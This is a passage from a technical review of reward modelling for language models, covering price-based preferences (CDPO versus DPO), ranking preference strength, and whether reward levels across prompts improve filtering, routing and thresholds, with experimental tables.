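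Whether dividing by each labeller's standard deviation does harm depends on which prompts each labeller sees. Suppose two labellers put a price on the difference between two responses, for equal numbers of dosage questions and limericks. One gives $10 for each dosage pair and $1 for each limerick pair, and the other gives $5 and $0.50. In half the pairs of each kind, the second response is better and we record the price as negative, so the average is zero. The standard deviations are 7.1 and 3.55, and after the division both labellers' prices become 1.4 and 0.14. This removes the difference in personal scale and keeps the 10 to 1 ratio between dosages and limericks. But if a nurse prices only dosages at $10 and a poet prices only limericks at $1, the division turns both prices into 1 and the ratio is lost. GRPO makes the same mistake when it divides each prompt's rewards by their standard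 deviation.

Assigning prompts to labellers at random would largely prevent this, but Whitfill and Slocum don't report how they assigned theirs. It would be safer to have every labeller price the same few pairs and use those prices to set each person's scale. Expressing improvements as multiples of a reference improvement also sets each person's scale, provided everyone uses the same reference.

### What the prices predict

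Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the prices contain information that choices don't. On held-out pairs, the gaps that CDPO predicted had 56 percent less squared error, measured against the labellers' prices, than the gaps DPO predicted. But only CDPO had been trained on the prices. If the prices average 0 and have a variance of 1, a model that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1, while one whose predictions have the same average and spread as the prices but no relation to them has an error of 2. A model can therefore halve its error without predicting any better which improvements matter. Comparing how well each model's gaps correlate with the prices would be fairer.

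Their further argument, that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the prices don't follow a logistic distribution, doesn't hold. The model assumes logistic errors in the judgement of a given pair, and makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

The first training experiment is more convincing. Labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, put a price on the improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each set a single parameter, the weight of the first model in a mixture of the two.

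If each policy always gives the same response to a prompt, DPO favours the policy that wins on more prompts, and CDPO favours the one with the higher total price. In our example, DPO would favour the polished policy, by two wins to one, and CDPO would favour the careful policy, by $10 to $2.

| Method | Chose the preferred model, all 401 cases | Chose the preferred model, 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
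|---|---|---|
| CDPO | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| DPO | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when the labeller had no preference between the models. That must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, CDPO chose the preferred model 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that prices reflect how much is at stake in a way that win counts don't, although the two methods agreed in 88 percent of cases. The result may overstate the advantage of prices because labellers may have added up their own prices when they chose between the models. It may also overstate it because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

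The second experiment was a simulation in which a reward model supplied the "true" rewards for pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. CDPO received the exact gap for each pair and DPO only the winner. When each method was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the increase in mean reward was 50 percent larger with CDPO than with DPO. CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000, and Whitfill and Slocum infer that prices would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many prices as choices. The experiment measures the benefit of perfect information about gaps, which is an upper limit on the benefit of real prices, because human prices contain errors. The simulated choices had no errors either, and errors in choices are the only source from which DPO could have learned the size of a gap.

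In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same Mistral model on the real prices. The table shows how often each policy favoured the labeller's preferred response on held-out pairs, for three values of the drift penalty β. The last two columns give more weight to pairs with higher prices.

| β | DPO | CDPO | DPO, weighted by price | CDPO, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
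| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO did better on the high-priced pairs in every row, as expected if it prioritizes important improvements. But at β = 0.25, both methods scored well below the 50 percent expected by chance. Changing β also affected the scores far more than changing the method, so it is hard to know how much to trust the differences between methods.

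In the main results, which use β = 0.1, CDPO won 5.9 percent of its contests against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard and DPO won 3.8 percent. CDPO's win rate was 55 percent higher in relative terms, but both models lost nearly all their contests, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error. The two models scored within 0.4 points of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. CDPO was also 2.4 points better than DPO on pairs that differed in substance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 11 points worse on pairs that differed in style. We would expect this trade-off if labellers put low prices on style.

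### Ranking preferences by strength

A developer can avoid numbers altogether by asking which of two preferences is stronger. For our prompts, the question might be "Which is the bigger improvement, from the dangerous dose to the right one or from the flat limerick to the livelier one?" Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, train on the answers by minimising

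−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

where each Δ is the policy's current gap for one preference. They treat Δ_weak as a fixed number, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

This comparison shows that the dosage gap is larger, but not whether it is ten times as large. To find that out, a developer would need intermediate answers to the parent's question, each better than the last by as much as one limerick is better than the other. If the gap were ten times as large, it would take ten such steps to get from the dangerous dose to the right one. Few datasets have that many responses to one prompt.

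Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer such questions about 5,000 preferences from UltraFeedback. Excluding ties, its answers matched the order implied by the dataset's own scores 75 percent of the time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these answers beat ordinary DPO on 62 percent of prompts, with a reward model as the judge. A version that used differences between the dataset's scores as margins won on 57 percent. But the rank correlation between the policy's gaps and those score differences was only 0.16, compared with 0.14 for ordinary DPO. Both the answers and the dataset's scores came from language models, so the study doesn't show whether people can answer these questions reliably.

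ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks many preferences at once and can use signals that take no extra effort to collect. One such signal is how long an annotator takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Because some annotators are slow at everything and long responses take longer to read, the method compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's judgements of responses of similar length.

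Within each group, it sorts the preferences from strongest to weakest, places an artificial preference with a gap of 0 at the end, and fits the Plackett-Luce model to the gaps. If one annotator decides faster on the dosage than on the limerick, the probability of that ranking with the true gaps is

[e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e¹ + e⁰)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰)] = 0.73

If the dosage gap shrinks to 1, the probability falls to 0.31, so training favours the larger gap. But a gap of 20 also gives 0.73, so the ranking again does not determine the ratio. For a group with only one preference, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

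In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank recovered the relative sizes of the gaps better than the Bradley-Terry model did, and matched its performance with 61 to 83 percent as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested three real signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses and graded each preference as slight or clear. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier.

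| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points better |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| Response time | Poor |

The response times may have failed because annotators also had to spend time grading and explaining their preferences. Stated grades may have helped so little because they were noisy and had only two levels.

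Agreement between annotators worked best, but it is a poor measure of how much the choice matters. It reflects only how often the four annotators chose a response, so ranking by agreement can still put a spelling correction above a medical one. The gain on RewardBench 2 isn't evidence against this, because the benchmark only compares responses to the same prompt.

Any ranking of this kind can link the units of two prompts only if preferences from both appear in the same group. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, comparing their rewards is "not grounded". Ranking the strength of those comparisons can help with the units, since a preference between poems and a preference between programs can share a group, but it can't help with the levels. Narrower groups also leave fewer links between prompts. Response times are easiest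 to interpret when one annotator judges responses of similar length and difficulty, but groups restricted in this way may never include both a question about a dosage and a request for a limerick.

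## Do ratings lead to better choices across prompts?

A reward model trained on ratings chooses better responses from a mixed pool of prompts if its loss includes each prompt's average rating. In the best-controlled experiment, this raised the average rating of the chosen responses by about 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Released reward models that learned only from same-prompt comparisons also have useful levels, although their loss doesn't require it. A preliminary test of whether better selection produces a better language model found no benefit.

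### Decisions that depend on levels

Developers mostly select across prompts when they filter training data, and the simplest filter applies the same cut-off to every example. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary documents into question-answer pairs and keeps only those that a small judge model scores at least 4 out of 5. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes filtering four datasets, each with its own cut-off, chosen through trial training runs. Separate cut-offs correct for score offsets between datasets, but not between prompts within a dataset.

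Using one cut-off for all prompts can also change the mix of topics in the data. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues had a language model write new prompts and scored each prompt by the lowest reward among several responses to it. Scores were distributed differently for each topic, so a single cut-off shifted the mix. They therefore generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept the highest-scoring one. This preserves the mix, but it keeps a poor prompt whenever all 32 are poor. The original shift was not necessarily an error, because if a model answers recipe questions better than tax questions, an accurate filter should keep more recipe questions.

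Levels also matter when a chatbot shows a response only if it is good enough. Best-of-n can't make this decision, because it returns the best of n responses even when all of them are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject every response they see. If rejecting has a reward of 0, the probability of choosing response i out of J is

exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

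Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards now changes the predicted chance of rejection, so the data now determine the level of those rewards. A positive score means annotators would rather have the response than nothing, but their standard for accepting a response can vary with the prompt. If they accept the better reply to "make it better" as readily as the flat limerick, the two get the same score, although their true values are 1 and 4.

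The zero point also depends on how often rejections occur in the data. If annotators reject every response in 10 percent of cases, and the developer repeats those cases until they make up half the dataset, the odds of rejection rise ninefold. Every score then falls by log 9, or about 2.2, and many acceptable responses get negative scores.

Rho and Lee use the scores to decide when to stop sampling. They sample responses in small batches and stop when one clears a threshold. In a test on film reviews with simulated labels, a strict threshold reduced false acceptances by 70 percent compared with ordinary best-of-n, and a looser one made generation 22 percent faster. They also point out that HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators reject both responses but left those cases out of training.

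Choosing which language model should answer a prompt depends on units, and only sometimes on levels. Hasanaliyev and colleagues send each prompt to the model i with the highest value of

(expected reward of model i on this prompt) − λ × (cost of model i)

where λ sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. Suppose a small model gives the worse response to each of our three prompts and a large model gives the better one, at an extra cost equivalent to 2 points. The gains are 10, 1 and 1, so only the dosage question should go to the large model. Adding 6 to both scores of C changes nothing. But dividing A's scores by 10 shrinks its gain to 1, and the parent then gets the dangerous dose from the small model.

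A cascade instead tries the small model first and passes the prompt on if the response scores too low. The small model's responses to A, B and C score −2, 4 and 0, so a cascade with a cut-off of 3 passes on A and C. If the reward model adds 6 to C's score, the response clears the cut-off and the user gets the small model's poor response. Cascades therefore need reward levels that are comparable across prompts.

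Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested their rule on five models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, assuming that cost is proportional to size. For all three reward models, the rule gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than always using one model or choosing at random. For two of the three, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. However, the same reward model was used to train the router and score its results, so this test could not reveal errors in the units. A further test used multiple-choice questions, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The rule again did well, nearly matching the one that used the categories.

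Levels can also help a developer decide where to use more computation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares rules for choosing which prompts to send to a second judge that uses more computation, after a first judge has scored four responses to each prompt. Picking the prompts where the top two scores were closest did no better than picking prompts at random. A rule that also used each prompt's average score captured 11 to 31 percent of the possible gain, depending on the budget. Prompts with low average scores tended to benefit most from the second judge.

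### How Poolwise measures a selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to test filtering directly. It takes a pool of responses to many prompts, a reward model's scores, a separate measure of quality and the number of responses to keep. It keeps the highest-scoring responses and reports their average quality. It separately reports how often the reward model correctly orders two responses to the same prompt. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples the prompts and redoes the selection each time.

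The main test uses the HelpSteer pool of 378 prompts with four responses each, and measures quality by human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Keeping a random 30 percent of the responses gives an average rating of 2.83. Keeping the 30 percent with the highest ratings gives 3.73, which no reward model can exceed.

Poolwise also divides a reward model's shortfall from this upper limit into two parts. In our example, the reward model with the extra 6 points on C selected responses worth 8, 1 and 0, an average of 3. If we keep its order within each prompt but change how many responses we take from each, the best set is worth 8, 5 and 4, an average of 5.7. The difference of 2.7 is the *allocation headroom*. The rest of the shortfall, which we could remove only by reordering responses to the same prompt, is the *ordering headroom*. It is zero here because the reward model ranks the responses to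 each prompt correctly.

For six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the allocation headroom on HelpSteer was 0.36 to 0.48 points, while the ordering headroom was only 0.04 to 0.06. Most of the shortfall therefore came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. No reward model could recover all of the allocation headroom, because the ideal allocation is calculated from the ratings, including their random errors.

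### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

The squared-error loss on a prompt's ratings splits into a part for differences within the prompt and a part for the prompt's mean, as described earlier. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the means matter. They trained three versions of the same reward model:

- **Correct means:** average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²
- **Permuted means:** the same loss, but with each prompt's mean rating h̄ replaced by another prompt's
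- **Omitted means:** average of (e − ē)² only

All three versions learn the same rating differences within each prompt. The permuted version is a test of whether having any target for the mean helps, for example by keeping scores in a normal range.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on HelpSteer ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. They repeated each condition with five random seeds and tested the models on 1,123 other prompts, keeping 30 percent of the responses.

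| Training target | Selected rating, 0.6B | Pairs ordered correctly, 0.6B | Selected rating, 1.7B | Pairs ordered correctly, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.297 | 0.734 | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| Permuted means | 3.175 | 0.737 | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| Omitted means | 3.202 | 0.742 | 3.226 | 0.761 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the reward model with correct means selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version with omitted means (interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the difference was positive for every seed. Random selection would give a rating of 2.85, and including the correct means increased the improvement over that baseline by about 30 percent. The version with omitted means ranked pairs of responses slightly better, however, so a developer who relied on a same-prompt benchmark would have picked the reward model that makes worse selections.

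The experiment is strong because only the target for the mean changed, but it may overstate the advantage. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the complete rating loss and reused them for the other two versions. The training and test ratings also came from the same annotation project. If annotators were more lenient on some kinds of prompt, the version with correct means would have learned that leniency and scored better on the test because of it.

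A second experiment partly addresses the last concern by training on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and testing on HelpSteer, which had different annotators and responses. It also included Bradley-Terry training on the same pairs. The table gives the results for the larger model.

| Training objective | Selected rating | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.222 | 0.681 |
| Permuted means | 3.144 | 0.664 |
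| Omitted means | 3.162 | 0.650 |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 |
| Bradley-Terry with the rating gap as margin | 3.072 | 0.668 |

Training on correct means beat Bradley-Terry training by 0.180 points. It also ordered pairs best here, but better ordering can explain only a small part of the gain. When each reward model instead chose the best of four responses to one prompt, the advantage over Bradley-Terry was only 0.016 points and could have been chance. Most of the gain must therefore come from how the reward model compares responses to different prompts.

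However, only a third of the 0.180 points can be credited to the mean ratings. Like Bradley-Terry, the version that omitted the means had no target for the level, yet it still beat Bradley-Terry by 0.120 points. Adding the rating gaps to the Bradley-Terry loss as margins helped little, so knowing the size of each gap doesn't explain this difference. Squared error stops the gap between two predicted rewards from growing once it matches the rating gap, which may distort the levels less. The researchers also tuned each objective separately, so the two had different training settings.

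HelpSteer2's human ratings have a between-prompt share of about zero, but pairs still differ in their average ratings, so the means can help.

### Removing the level from released models

A developer can also remove the levels from an existing reward model's scores without training a new model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two small language models to generate 12 extra "reference" responses to each HelpSteer prompt, then subtracted the references' average score from the score of every response to that prompt. This centering keeps the order of responses within each prompt, so any change in the quality of the selection comes from the levels.

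If the levels were arbitrary noise, removing them should improve the selection. It made the selection worse for all six reward models.

| Reward model | Learned from | Selected responses replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
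| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

The change equals the fraction of responses replaced times the difference in average rating between the new responses and the ones they replace. For the first model, the new responses had an average rating of 2.65 and the old ones 3.31, so the change is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Centering removed about three quarters of this model's advantage over random selection.

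The three models that learned from pairs lost about twice as much on average as the three that learned from ratings. This doesn't mean that their levels were better, because before centering they selected responses with lower average ratings (3.20 to 3.27, compared with 3.28 to 3.33 for the rating-trained models). But that comparison is unfair, because two of the rating-trained models were trained on HelpSteer ratings.

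The result holds on other measures of quality. In a pool of news summaries, centering lowered the selected summaries' coverage of key facts for five of the six models, by up to 5 percentage points. On IFEval, where software checks whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, centering lowered the proportion of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models, a drop that lenient annotators can't explain. Centering the ratings that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave as judges also led to worse selections, by 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer.

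The choice of references affects the size of the loss. With six references from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and the smallest could have been due to chance. Neither removing only part of the level nor recalibrating scores with the references clearly beat the raw scores.

### Where pair-trained models get their levels

As we saw earlier, features that make a response lose to others on the same prompt, such as refusals, also lower the scores of whole prompts. We still need to know which features matter most.

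Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Reward-model scores of responses to the same original prompt still clustered together, presumably because those responses shared a topic and style. But a reward model's average score for a prompt now had little correlation with the average human rating. The correlation was between −0.03 and 0.15, compared with 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts.

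The useful part of the level therefore seems to come from checking the response against its prompt. A reward model trained on pairs has to learn whether a response does what the user asked, because this often decides which response annotators prefer. Whether it does so depends on more than how it compares with its rival. If all four summaries of an article miss the point, each can get a low score, even though no annotator compared them with summaries of another article.

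Other parts of the level look like bias. When the researchers split HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts into a shorter and a longer half, all 17 released models they tested gave lower average rewards to responses to the longer prompts. Human ratings hardly differed between the halves, and for ten of the models the difference was clearly larger than in the human ratings. A filter using these models' scores would discard too many responses to long prompts.

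### Why a high between-prompt share is not enough

If levels are useful, we might expect the best reward model for filtering to be the one whose scores vary most between prompts. The released models have higher between-prompt shares than the human ratings. The six described above had shares of 0.34 to 0.64 on HelpSteer2, where the human share is about zero. A larger group of 18 had shares of 0.45 to 0.65 on HelpSteer, where the human share is 0.26.

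But the share measures only where the variation lies, not whether the scores are right. If a reward model added 100 points to both replies to "make it better", nearly all the variance would lie between prompts, and every selection would include the two least useful replies. The share can also change without affecting the selection, because squaring a set of positive scores changes the share but leaves the responses in the same order.

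A low share doesn't guarantee good choices either. Among nine reward models and judges on HelpSteer, the one with the lowest share and the one with the highest accuracy on RewardBench both selected worse responses than the best one did.

### Does better selection produce a better language model?

A set of highly rated responses is useful only if training on it helps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data twice, once by raw scores and once by centered scores, keeping 30 percent each time. The two selections shared a little under half their contents. The researchers then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Both trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of their comparisons with the original model, and neither of two judges preferred one trained model to the other.

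This test was very unlikely to detect a benefit. Training barely changed the model's win rate, whichever data was used, and the judges were unreliable. When the researchers reversed the order of the two responses, one judge kept its verdict for about a quarter of the prompts and the other for about a tenth. DPO also ignores the levels. Training a model to imitate the selected responses would be a more direct test.

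Better selection might not help much, because a filter that uses levels favours prompts that the language model already answers well. After centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected HelpSteer responses came from the third of prompts with the best responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the worst third. The centered selection had lower ratings, but it covered more of the prompts where the model has something to learn.

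### When the levels are good but the order is poor

A test that pools all prompts can hide the opposite weakness, which is that the scores are poor at distinguishing between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100 and compared its scores with reference labels. Across all responses, the correlation was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores reduced the correlation to 0.27.

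To see what this means for best-of-n, Landesberg calculated the *recovery*:

(quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

It was 21.0 percent. The judge found the best of four responses 31.6 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25.

We can work out how much of the overall correlation came from the levels. Prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels, which leaves 26 and 19 percent within prompts. Differences within prompts therefore contribute

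0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

to the correlation of 0.47, and differences between prompts contribute the other 0.41. A judge that gave every response to a prompt the same score could have had a correlation of at least 0.41 and been no use at all for best-of-n.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67 percent of the time. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg also asked GPT-5 directly which response was better. This reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery in this best-of-2 test from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad response, which raised both recovery figures. Even so, GPT-5 could clearly detect differences that its scores didn't show.

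Direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter best-of-4 test, where the judge compared all six possible pairs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3 percent of the gain with comparisons and 26.2 percent with scores, while GPT-5 recovered 68.6 and 79.8 percent. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's scores also recovered far more of the gain here than in the main test, so the results may depend heavily on the prompts and labels. The results are still a reason to test both methods before choosing one.

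Asking for the same score several times and taking the average also reduces ties, and it preserves the level of the scores. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99 to 29 percent, and accuracy rose from 48.4 to 51.4 percent.

Tied scores within a prompt do less harm when a developer filters a pool of responses. In the Poolwise test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave equal scores to 36 percent of same-prompt pairs. The responses it selected still had an average rating of 3.23, about the same as those the dedicated reward models selected.

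### How to test a reward model for each use

These results point to a different test for each decision.

| Use of the scores | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Recovery, on responses from the language model the developer will use, with ties counted as random choices |
| Filtering a pool | Average quality of the selected set, at the fraction the developer plans to keep |
| Accepting above a threshold | Proportion of bad responses among those accepted, on new prompts and for each type of prompt |
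| Routing between language models | Quality gained for a given cost, judged by something other than the reward model |
| Ranking whole language models | Agreement between average scores and average quality, with the same prompts for every model |

The test set should resemble the real decision. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Every language model should also be tested on the same prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts in 20 trials. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set in up to 12 of the trials, depending on the reward model.

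There is only weak evidence so far that the matching test leads developers to a better reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the HelpSteer prompts to choose among nine reward models and judges, either by the quality of the set of responses each one selected or by same-prompt accuracy. On the other half, choosing by the quality of the selected set gave responses rated 0.040 points higher than choosing by same-prompt accuracy. The advantage disappeared when they left out 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Same-prompt accuracy ignores such prompts, but a filter must still keep or reject their responses.

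Thresholds need the most care, because a good ranking doesn't show where the cut-off should be. The test by Peng and colleagues on satisfied and dissatisfied users doesn't show this either, since adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change its result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. It kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. Some of this increase may be correct, because HelpSteer2 includes responses from stronger language models, but a developer couldn't know that without new labels.

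If the score is a probability that a response is correct, a developer can check it against the results. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this with measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). A single calibration worked across several domains but failed on code, where the judge couldn't run the program and so missed errors that appeared only in unusual cases. A threshold that works for mathematics may therefore accept too many faulty programs.

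Accurately predicting preferences does not show that a reward model will make good choices across prompts. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reward models' predicted probabilities for rankings of responses match how often those rankings occur. How well they matched was strongly but not perfectly related to benchmark accuracy. For responses to the same prompt, these probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so a reward model could predict every one of them correctly and still accept the wrong responses at any fixed threshold.
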